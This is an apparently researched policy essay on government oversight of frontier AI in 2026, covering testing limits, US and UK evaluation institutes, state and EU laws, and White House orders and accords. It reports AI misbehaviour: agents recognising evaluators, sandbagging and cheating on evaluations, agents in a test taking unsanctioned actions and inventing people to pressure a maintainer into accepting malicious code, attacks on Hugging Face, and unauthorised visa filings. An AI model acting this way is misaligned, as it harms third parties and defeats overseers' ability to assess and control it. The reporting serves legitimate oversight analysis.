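Success on Zero Energy is good evidence that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have it. AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger computing allowance or different instructions, and it describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". In separate work, AISI found that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes which tasks it can solve and how fast the frontier seems to move. A regulator can therefore use success on a test like this to justify blocking a model, but it cannot treat failure as proof that the model is safe.

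A model that recognises a test is harder to assess, because it could hide an ability or behave better than it would in use. In April 2026 AISI reported on putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment). Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This is evidence that a model can work out who is testing it, though not that it would then behave differently.

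AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, from December 2025, tested whether one team could identify models that another team had trained to underperform on purpose. It could not do so reliably. Briefly training the models on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but testers can do that only if the developer gives them much deeper access than a customer has. Cheating can also make scores too high, and AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

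Testing can be dangerous, whether a government or a company does it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber challenge that it ran 122 times in July 2026, on seven models with internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, and it remains unsure how far the agent believed the scenario was fictional.

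The agents' activity began on July 25, but AISI noticed only on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through an anonymity network. AISI then contained the incident within about an hour. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that no legitimate solution existed, much as a flawed test had misled OpenAI's agents before they attacked Hugging Face. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's first head, praised AISI's candour but pointed out that nobody had fully monitored the agent in real time, as in two comparable cases at companies. So a public body with good staff made much the same mistakes as OpenAI in the same month, though it quickly corrected one of them by keeping Zero Energy off the internet.

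Better tests would not help a government assess models that developers never hand over. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *AI leaders beg* that many OpenAI and Anthropic staff think their companies' strongest internal models have become too dangerous to release. If the staff are right, a rule requiring tests before release would miss those models, even while the companies were using them for research. Anthropic disclosed on November 30 that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but outsiders know about it only because Anthropic told them.

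Developers hold most of the other evidence too, such as training records and logs of how their staff use a model. METR had to leave most of the information it found most informative out of its published study of Anthropic. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors whom the companies select. AISI's work is an exception, but AISI sees only what a company agrees to show it.

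Oversight can therefore still work despite the limits of testing, but those limits affect which form is sensible. A licence that depended on one test of one finished model would offer much less protection than it seemed to. A legal right to examine internal models and documents and speak to staff would give a government more of the knowledge it lacks, which favours embedded evaluators and audits. Tests would still be useful for catching specified dangers.

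### The American testing office

The United States has its own institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress has not yet given it a basis in law, though a House committee unanimously approved a bill to do so in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI cannot compel a company to submit a model or stop one from releasing it, so companies work with it voluntarily.

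CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At the $400,000 salary that Karpf saw Anthropic advertise for entry-level jobs, $10 million would pay for 25 people and leave nothing for computers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget is more than $900 million. The House bill would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

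CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. The next one, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. By November, according to ABC News, the administration had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

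The centre has also stopped publishing its research. In July it published a joint assessment with AISI, which found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading American models at hacking. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had ended. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. Both could be right, but outsiders cannot check whether findings have been softened if they are not published.

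Much of the shortage is a matter of choice. Britain has a far smaller economy and fewer frontier developers, yet it funds an institute eight times the size of CAISI. The computing for GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs cost roughly $2,000, and the main expense is employing people who can build a range like Zero Energy. CAISI could not run a credible licensing system now, and if a law gave it that job without the staff, it would either approve models without adequate review or delay them for no good reason. It could enforce a duty to publish documents or report incidents with far fewer experts than licensing would need.

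The administration could also make up the shortage by relying on industry. The director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body would easily find experts, but the government would then depend on the companies' experts to judge whether the companies' standards were good enough.

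### Slow laws and fast models

David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge mentions an early British inquiry into the motor car whose members thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

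The European Union's AI Act illustrates the first half of the dilemma. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and the draft had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added some before it passed, and developers' duties under those rules began in August 2025, more than four years after the proposal. The US Congress can act much faster in an emergency. It passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of September 11, 2001, but many members had hardly read it.

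AI models change a great deal in that time. AISI estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that frontier models can complete reliably, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it thought that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If the February rate continued, the tasks would become almost six times as long in a year, which is quick for a bill to become law. (Bills now before Congress add delayed start dates on top.)

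AISI's own tests go out of date almost as quickly. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). AISI meant the Zero Energy test to last, but OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it. If a legislature had written The Last Ones into a statute in April, the standard would have been obsolete by the end of the year.

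A common reply is that legislators should write the duties into law and let an agency set the technical thresholds. A duty to test for dangerous hacking ability remains useful even after a particular test becomes outdated. The EU's AI Act works partly this way, since the Commission can change the amount of computing power above which a model is presumed to pose systemic risk. Congress did something similar for drugs in 1984, when it let the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug, on 30 days' notice, if it was an imminent hazard to public safety. Chemists had been slightly altering the molecules of banned drugs and selling the results legally before regulators could ban those too.

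The objection is that an agency that sets the threshold decides whom the law covers, and could place the line just above a favoured company's model or just below an unpopular one's. The secret benchmark in the administration's voluntary framework is an extreme case, because officials can update it overnight and nobody outside can tell whether they had a good reason. Agencies that follow the ordinary procedure are easier to check but slower, because they have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer them, which often takes more than a year. Since 2024, American courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to explicitly grant the power to set the threshold.

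The drug law is one model for limiting this discretion. A temporary ban expires unless the government completes the slower procedure for a permanent one, and the attorney general must consider factors listed by Congress. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1991. An AI statute could similarly let an agency change a threshold at short notice, require it to publish its reasons, and cancel the change after a year unless the agency had justified it through the full procedure. The agency could still make a bad decision, but the decision would expire by default.

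The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and the technology is hard to control once it is widely used. People often cite the first problem as a reason not to regulate early, but the second is a reason not to wait. Collingridge recommended choosing decisions that are easy to correct. A needless test might delay a model's release by a month, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Statutes are hard to correct too. A 1986 law let the police read emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, because people then rarely kept emails that long, and Congress left the rule in place for decades after people had begun to keep them longer.

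Speed is therefore a serious problem for detailed rules, especially lists of required safety measures, but a much smaller one for broad duties. It even favours some kinds of oversight, such as embedded evaluators, who already work inside a company and don't need a new statute to look at a new model. Testing can also be quick once the test exists, as AISI's four days with GPT-6.2 Astra show, provided somebody keeps paying for harder ranges.

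### Whether rules at home hand others the lead

The objection from reach is that strict American rules would slow American developers while Chinese companies and publishers of open-weight models carried on. The same dangerous systems would appear a little later, from people the US government cannot inspect, and America would have given up its lead without becoming safer. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

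How much harm a delay does depends on how far behind the others are. In July 2026 AISI found that two recent open-weight models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. But AISI warns that its finding can't be used to predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps, and China's models also came out behind in the joint test of Kimi K3. These measurements cover only the hacking ability of released models.

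A single delay would shorten a lead of this size once, while a lasting slowdown would eventually erase it. A week of testing before release would use up very little of the lead, and the developer could keep improving its next model in the meantime. A three-month delay to development would leave a lead of one to four months. If a law held American progress to 80% of China's pace indefinitely, America would lose about a fifth of a month of its lead every month. A four-month lead would then last 20 months, and a seven-month lead just under three years. The objection is therefore weak against tests, audits and disclosure, but strong against a permanent limit on pace that only one country adopts.

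Chinese developers might also slow down if American ones did, because some of their progress comes from copying. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it favours tougher treatment of Chinese rivals. If the accusation is right, delaying a model's release would also delay attempts to copy it.

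China also restricts its AI companies, though the objection tends to assume it doesn't. Since August 2023, developers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to register them with the government and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public. Hundreds have done so. This is closer to licensing than anything in American federal law. DeepSeek and its competitors narrowed the gap while subject to these rules, which is fairly good evidence that a filing requirement doesn't ruin an industry. However, the rules are mainly about political censorship, and they exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, so they are poor evidence that China would restrain a dangerous research model.

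The United States can also protect its lead by restricting its rivals' supplies. Since October 2022 it has limited exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. But smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale, though the number of chips involved is very uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The government has also wavered on the policy. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

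Amodei wants to combine limits on the pace of AI development at home with firm export controls. The two policies work together because slowing a rival by a month adds as much to a country's lead as speeding up by a month, and it doesn't require anyone to skip a safety test. A government that rejects safety rules for fear of losing its lead is inconsistent if it also sells its rivals better chips.

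Open-weight models are a harder problem than China itself. The US government can make an American publisher test a model before posting it, and can stop American companies from selling access to a foreign one, but it cannot prevent a criminal from downloading a model once it is posted. If the July gap held, anyone could get an open model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills sometime between March and June 2027. Safeguards built into such models may not last. AISI found in October that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models for protein research worked well, but that further training could undo the effect.

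So oversight of the leading developers provides months of protection from misuse, which can still be very valuable if defenders use the time. OpenAI offers a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions to approved security specialists, who can look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have a similar tool. Openly available models help defenders too, as Hugging Face found when it used one to analyse the attack on its servers. But a few months is not long for a hospital or a water company to replace old software, and a government that relied only on controlling frontier developers would be poorly prepared when that protection ended. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to emphasise resilience for this part of the problem.

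Foreign competition matters less when the danger is a company losing control of its own models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an American company's test, so an American inspector could examine them without any Chinese developer's cooperation. Rules against that kind of accident protect people even if other countries do nothing.

### The hotline and the proposed pact

A permanent limit on pace needs at least some agreement between the United States and China. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. In a footnote, Amodei welcomed this and the encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline could help a good deal in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, which did not know for days whose agents were responsible. A Chinese company in the same position might well suspect the American government.

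The precedents are mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests that August. But a hotline works only if the other side answers, and China's defence minister declined a call from the Pentagon after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The AI hotline also doesn't commit either country to slow down, inspect anything or accept inspection.

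In November 2026, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for something more ambitious, a global pact built on the principle that humans must always control AI. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea, as VandeHei and Allen report. So far it is only a proposal, and Britain cannot bind the United States or China, the two countries that matter most. Governments have agreed on similar principles before. In 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither agreement created inspections or penalties. Britain, under an earlier prime minister, and the United States both declined to sign a much vaguer statement at the Paris summit in 2025.

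To restrain anyone, a pact would have to define "control" and give each country a way to check on the others. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed them underground because the two sides could not agree on the inspections needed to verify a ban. Satellites can find a large AI data centre today but cannot show what its computers are doing. To prove it was keeping to a limit on pace, a country would have to let foreigners examine some of its most valuable secrets or find a technical way to prove compliance without revealing them. Until that is possible, an incident hotline and shared testing methods are about as much as the two governments can reasonably trust each other to carry out.

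## Rules and voluntary commitments now in force

California and the European Union already have binding rules for frontier developers, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. As of December 2026, the US federal government has no such law. It relies on voluntary arrangements, most of them set up since June, and on older laws, mainly export controls, that Congress wrote for other purposes.

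### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, fifteen months after the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a total that includes any later fine-tuning. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about a month to reach that threshold.

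Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including their affiliates' revenue. A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in certain ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's control.

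With each new model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments and says how much outside evaluators were involved. Every three months, it also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. These summaries give the state some information about models that the company doesn't sell, but only what the company reports.

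Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act also protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger. Its penalties go up to $1 million per violation, which is about what OpenAI and Anthropic together take in every five minutes at their July rate. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

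SB 53 makes a company's published promises legally binding but sets no safety standard of its own. A company can change a promise it no longer wants to keep if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. This avoids the rigid list of requirements that Amodei warns about, but it also lets a company comply easily by writing a vague framework.

In the first public dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own safety framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI answered that the framework required them only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. No penalty under SB 53 has become public.

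The Act may not have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. A critical safety incident normally involves death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the attack caused none of these. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, so lawyers could argue either way. If the Act's purpose is to learn from near misses, its reporting threshold is probably in the wrong place, because it may not cover the best-known accident of the year.

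### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold and the duty to publish a safety framework. Developers will have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) reports that the state has opened registration for large developers. Registration identifies the developers to the state but does not involve approving their models. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

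The New York legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and cut the fines. The state therefore came fairly close to having a legal ground for refusing a release, though the company would have judged the risk itself and the state would have gone to court afterwards.

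Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Like New York's law, it takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits don't begin until 2028. Under SB 53, by contrast, regulators have to rely largely on the company and on whistleblowers to learn whether it follows its framework. Neither the New York law nor the Illinois law has taken effect, so there is no record of compliance to judge yet.

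### The federal order against state laws

President Trump tried to stop this kind of state legislation with an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also restricts federal money, such as broadband grants, for states that don't follow a proposed national framework, according to the AGORA database entry *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

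A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Only an act of Congress, or a federal rule based on one, can preempt it. Otherwise, the government has to persuade a court that the law is invalid. For now, developers still have to obey SB 53. The order did not deter New York, whose governor signed the RAISE Act within ten days of it, or Illinois, which passed its law the following summer. It may have made other states more cautious, but that is harder to observe.

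### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers smaller models and companies than the American laws do. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, regardless of the company's revenue. The European Commission can also designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, which can be long before training ends.

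The company then has to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Makers of all general-purpose models have to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-weight models. These duties began on August 2, 2025. Makers of models released before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

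Most large developers meet the duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which came out in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The code's chapter on safety and security is much more specific than the Act. A signatory gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale, with a short extension in some cases, and normally brings in independent evaluators. It has to send a first report on an incident within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to someone's health.

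OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty, but the company still has to obey the Act.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This is the clearest statutory power over a finished frontier model in any of the laws described here, but the Commission uses it after the model is on sale, and companies don't need the Commission's approval to launch.

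In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the earliest. The dates for general-purpose models stayed the same. There have been no fines under the rules for general-purpose models so far, which is unsurprising because the power to impose fines is only four months old.

### What the June order asks of developers

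The US federal government has been getting access to AI models by agreement. In May 2026, the Commerce Department signed deals to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements. On June 2, Trump signed an order that set up a common framework.

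The text published by the Executive Office of the President sets out three steps. First, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides this using a classified benchmark. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. After that, the developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early and use it to strengthen their defences.

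The order sets a period of at most 30 days before release to the trusted partners. It sets no interval between their access and public release. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a wait before public release. Breaking Defense (2026), for instance, calls them 30 days "prior to publication".

Breaking Defense also argues that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's benchmarking, even though the rest is voluntary. This is true of models already on sale, which the agency can test as any other customer could. But the order gives the NSA no power to demand unreleased models, the ones for which a test before release would matter.

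The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a pathogen would not be covered. Open-weight models aren't covered either. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) cites people familiar with the framework as saying that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that "state-of-the-art" has no clear definition. Excluding open models is odd, since nobody can recall them once they are released, but officials may have reasoned that models some months behind the leaders have few unexpected capabilities.

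The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), does not plan to publish it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft, but that no participant had publicly described a final agreement by August 12. Secrecy is easier to justify for the hacking tests than for the procedure or the definition of a covered model.

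The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points to other gaps in the order. Developers can decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the dangers. The order provides no new money, and collecting sensitive details about many models on federal computers would make those computers an attractive target for spies.

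### Do releases now wait for government approval?

One clause of the order provides that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the clause limits only that section, and another preserves whatever powers federal agencies have under existing law. The Commerce Department used such a power ten days after Trump signed the order.

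Anthropic had just released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials had asked it to pause the release, without success, an official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). On June 12 the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models, with penalties for disobeying. Under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as an export even inside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company switched both models off for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

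Anthropic believed the reason was a jailbreak, a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards. It said that the government described the technique only verbally, and that the demonstration it reviewed found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government has not published the letter, which makes the government's case harder to assess. The official quoted by Axios said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, which might take a few weeks. If the danger was serious, officials had a good reason to act within hours, and no AI statute gave them a better way to do it.

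Export controls are a poor substitute for a statutory process for blocking the release of AI models. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without a published standard, and Congress has exempted most decisions under the export law from ordinary court review. It is also debatable whether letting customers use a model over the internet counts as an export, since the department had generally treated remote use of software differently from sending someone a copy. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a release, but it asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

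In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, but this testing did not protect the company from the controls. Anthropic restored access at the end of June, after the department relaxed them. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the intervening work as making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. His description does not specify what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

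In late June the administration turned next to OpenAI, asking it to limit the release of GPT-5.6. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), Sam Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases. At first only government-approved organisations could use GPT-5.6. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The general launch followed on July 9.

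Accounts of this episode conflict. A source told Axios that the administration had approved OpenAI's release, and sources cited by Tom's Hardware claimed that Lutnick had called Altman to warn against a public release without prior approval. But in a statement quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases rested entirely with the companies.

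The official was right that no published rule required OpenAI to wait, and the company could legally have refused. But two weeks earlier, Anthropic had refused a request to pause, and the department had then stopped it from using its best models. OpenAI must have known this, so the department's request to it was hardly an ordinary one. The evidence for the telephone call is anonymous and second-hand, so it deserves less weight than OpenAI's statement that a staggered release was not what it preferred.

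Two of the summer's most important releases waited for the government, one because it was legally required to and the other under pressure. Two cases are too few to show that approval has become routine, and both came before the framework was ready. The administration may now settle such matters quietly during the 30-day review, or it may have stopped holding releases back. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can learn which only from companies and leaks.

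### The September accord and the task force

In September the administration turned its attention from hacking to a wider set of dangers, after several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other people's systems during tests. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, did not sign.

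The accord consists of one page of text and one of signatures. It describes what it calls four layers of controls, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical weapons, and that keep the model from hacking into systems in ways nobody intended.
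2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them.

This covers more than the June order because it applies during training and includes biology and loss of control. But the auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four commitments, as Mascellino describes them, requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. Karpf's worry about evaluators who depend on the company for access fully applies here.

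The accord creates no legal duties, though it says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A broken public promise can still have legal consequences because the Federal Trade Commission may treat it as deceiving customers, but nobody has tested that on the accord.

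Five days later, Trump announced a task force to follow it up, the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission is one of its vice chairs. The task force adopted a charter on October 15 and has 120 days for its work (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), which gives it until about mid-February 2027. It has also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models.

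On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had filled in a public web form and submitted 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the model did not break into any of the department's systems. A day later the task force announced that AI companies must report and fix such incidents, and called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the instruction as a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over the companies. But the statement included no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A task force cannot create a legal duty by announcing one, so the instruction is best understood as a strongly worded request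 from officials whom companies do not want to antagonize.

The instruction may still be useful, because companies that took it seriously would report far more than SB 53 requires. The visa applications, for example, injured nobody, so they would probably not count as a critical safety incident under the California law. The State Department learned of the May application about five months later.

At a meeting in early December, the six companies agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. By December 31, each is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and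 that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could keep its December promise on audits by signing a contract. The value of the audits will depend on what the auditors may see, which the deadlines don't cover.

### One model, from training to release

Suppose an American company with $5 billion in annual revenue starts training a model in January 2027, using more than 10²⁶ operations. Its staff use the model from April, and the company wants to sell it in the United States and Europe in July. The company has signed the EU's code and the White House accord.

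| Stage | Which authority learns something | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|
| Training begins | The European Commission, within two weeks of the company knowing that it will pass 10²⁵ operations | Nobody |
| Staff use the model | California's Office of Emergency Services, in a summary every three months | Nobody in the ordinary course |
| An agent escapes during a test | New York within 72 hours and California within 15 days, if the harm is grave enough; the SI Force, if the company follows its instruction | Nobody directly, though a state can sue |
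| Early access | The NSA and other agencies, for up to 30 days, if the company agrees | Nobody under the June order; the Commerce Department, if it imposes export controls |
| Launch | The EU's AI Office, in a full report; everyone else, in a published summary | The Commerce Department, in the same way |
| On the market | The EU's AI Office, when there are serious incidents; state officials, through whistleblowers | The European Commission, which can restrict or recall the model in Europe; the Commerce Department |

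A government office in Brussels is the first to learn about this American model. President Biden's 2023 order entitled Washington to early notice by requiring developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The American agencies that now test models can learn a great deal about this one in the spring, but only if the company invites them.

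No authority has a routine power to stop the company from training the model or using it internally. The Commerce Department might be able to do so indirectly. Its letter to Anthropic covered foreign employees, and a similar letter in April would deny many of this company's researchers access to their own model. But that restriction would depend on the researchers' citizenship rather than the danger of the experiment, and American staff could continue the work.

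Suppose an agent attacked another company's servers in May, much as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, the agent's developer might reasonably conclude that it had no legal duty to tell any of these authorities. The victim would have to discover the attack on its own. State officials could sue afterwards, as California has sued OpenAI, and a court could order the developer to change its methods, but probably not before the July launch.

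The company could also skip the 30-day review, withdraw from the accord and ignore the SI Force without breaking any federal law, because all three are voluntary. It would still have to publish a framework to comply with California, New York and Illinois law, and submit its notification and report to the Commission. The Commerce Department would learn about the model's abilities on launch day, at the same time as the public, and would then have to decide quickly whether to send another letter.

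## The powers proposed in Congress

In early December 2026, members of Congress had four main proposals for replacing such letters with a law. Three of them, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department oversee evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The fourth, the Ban Superintelligence Act, would outlaw superintelligence permanently. Barrett reports that it would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that it would pause advanced AI development until new federal safety rules are in place.

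| | SAFE | MONITOR | Revised FRONTIER | Ban Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
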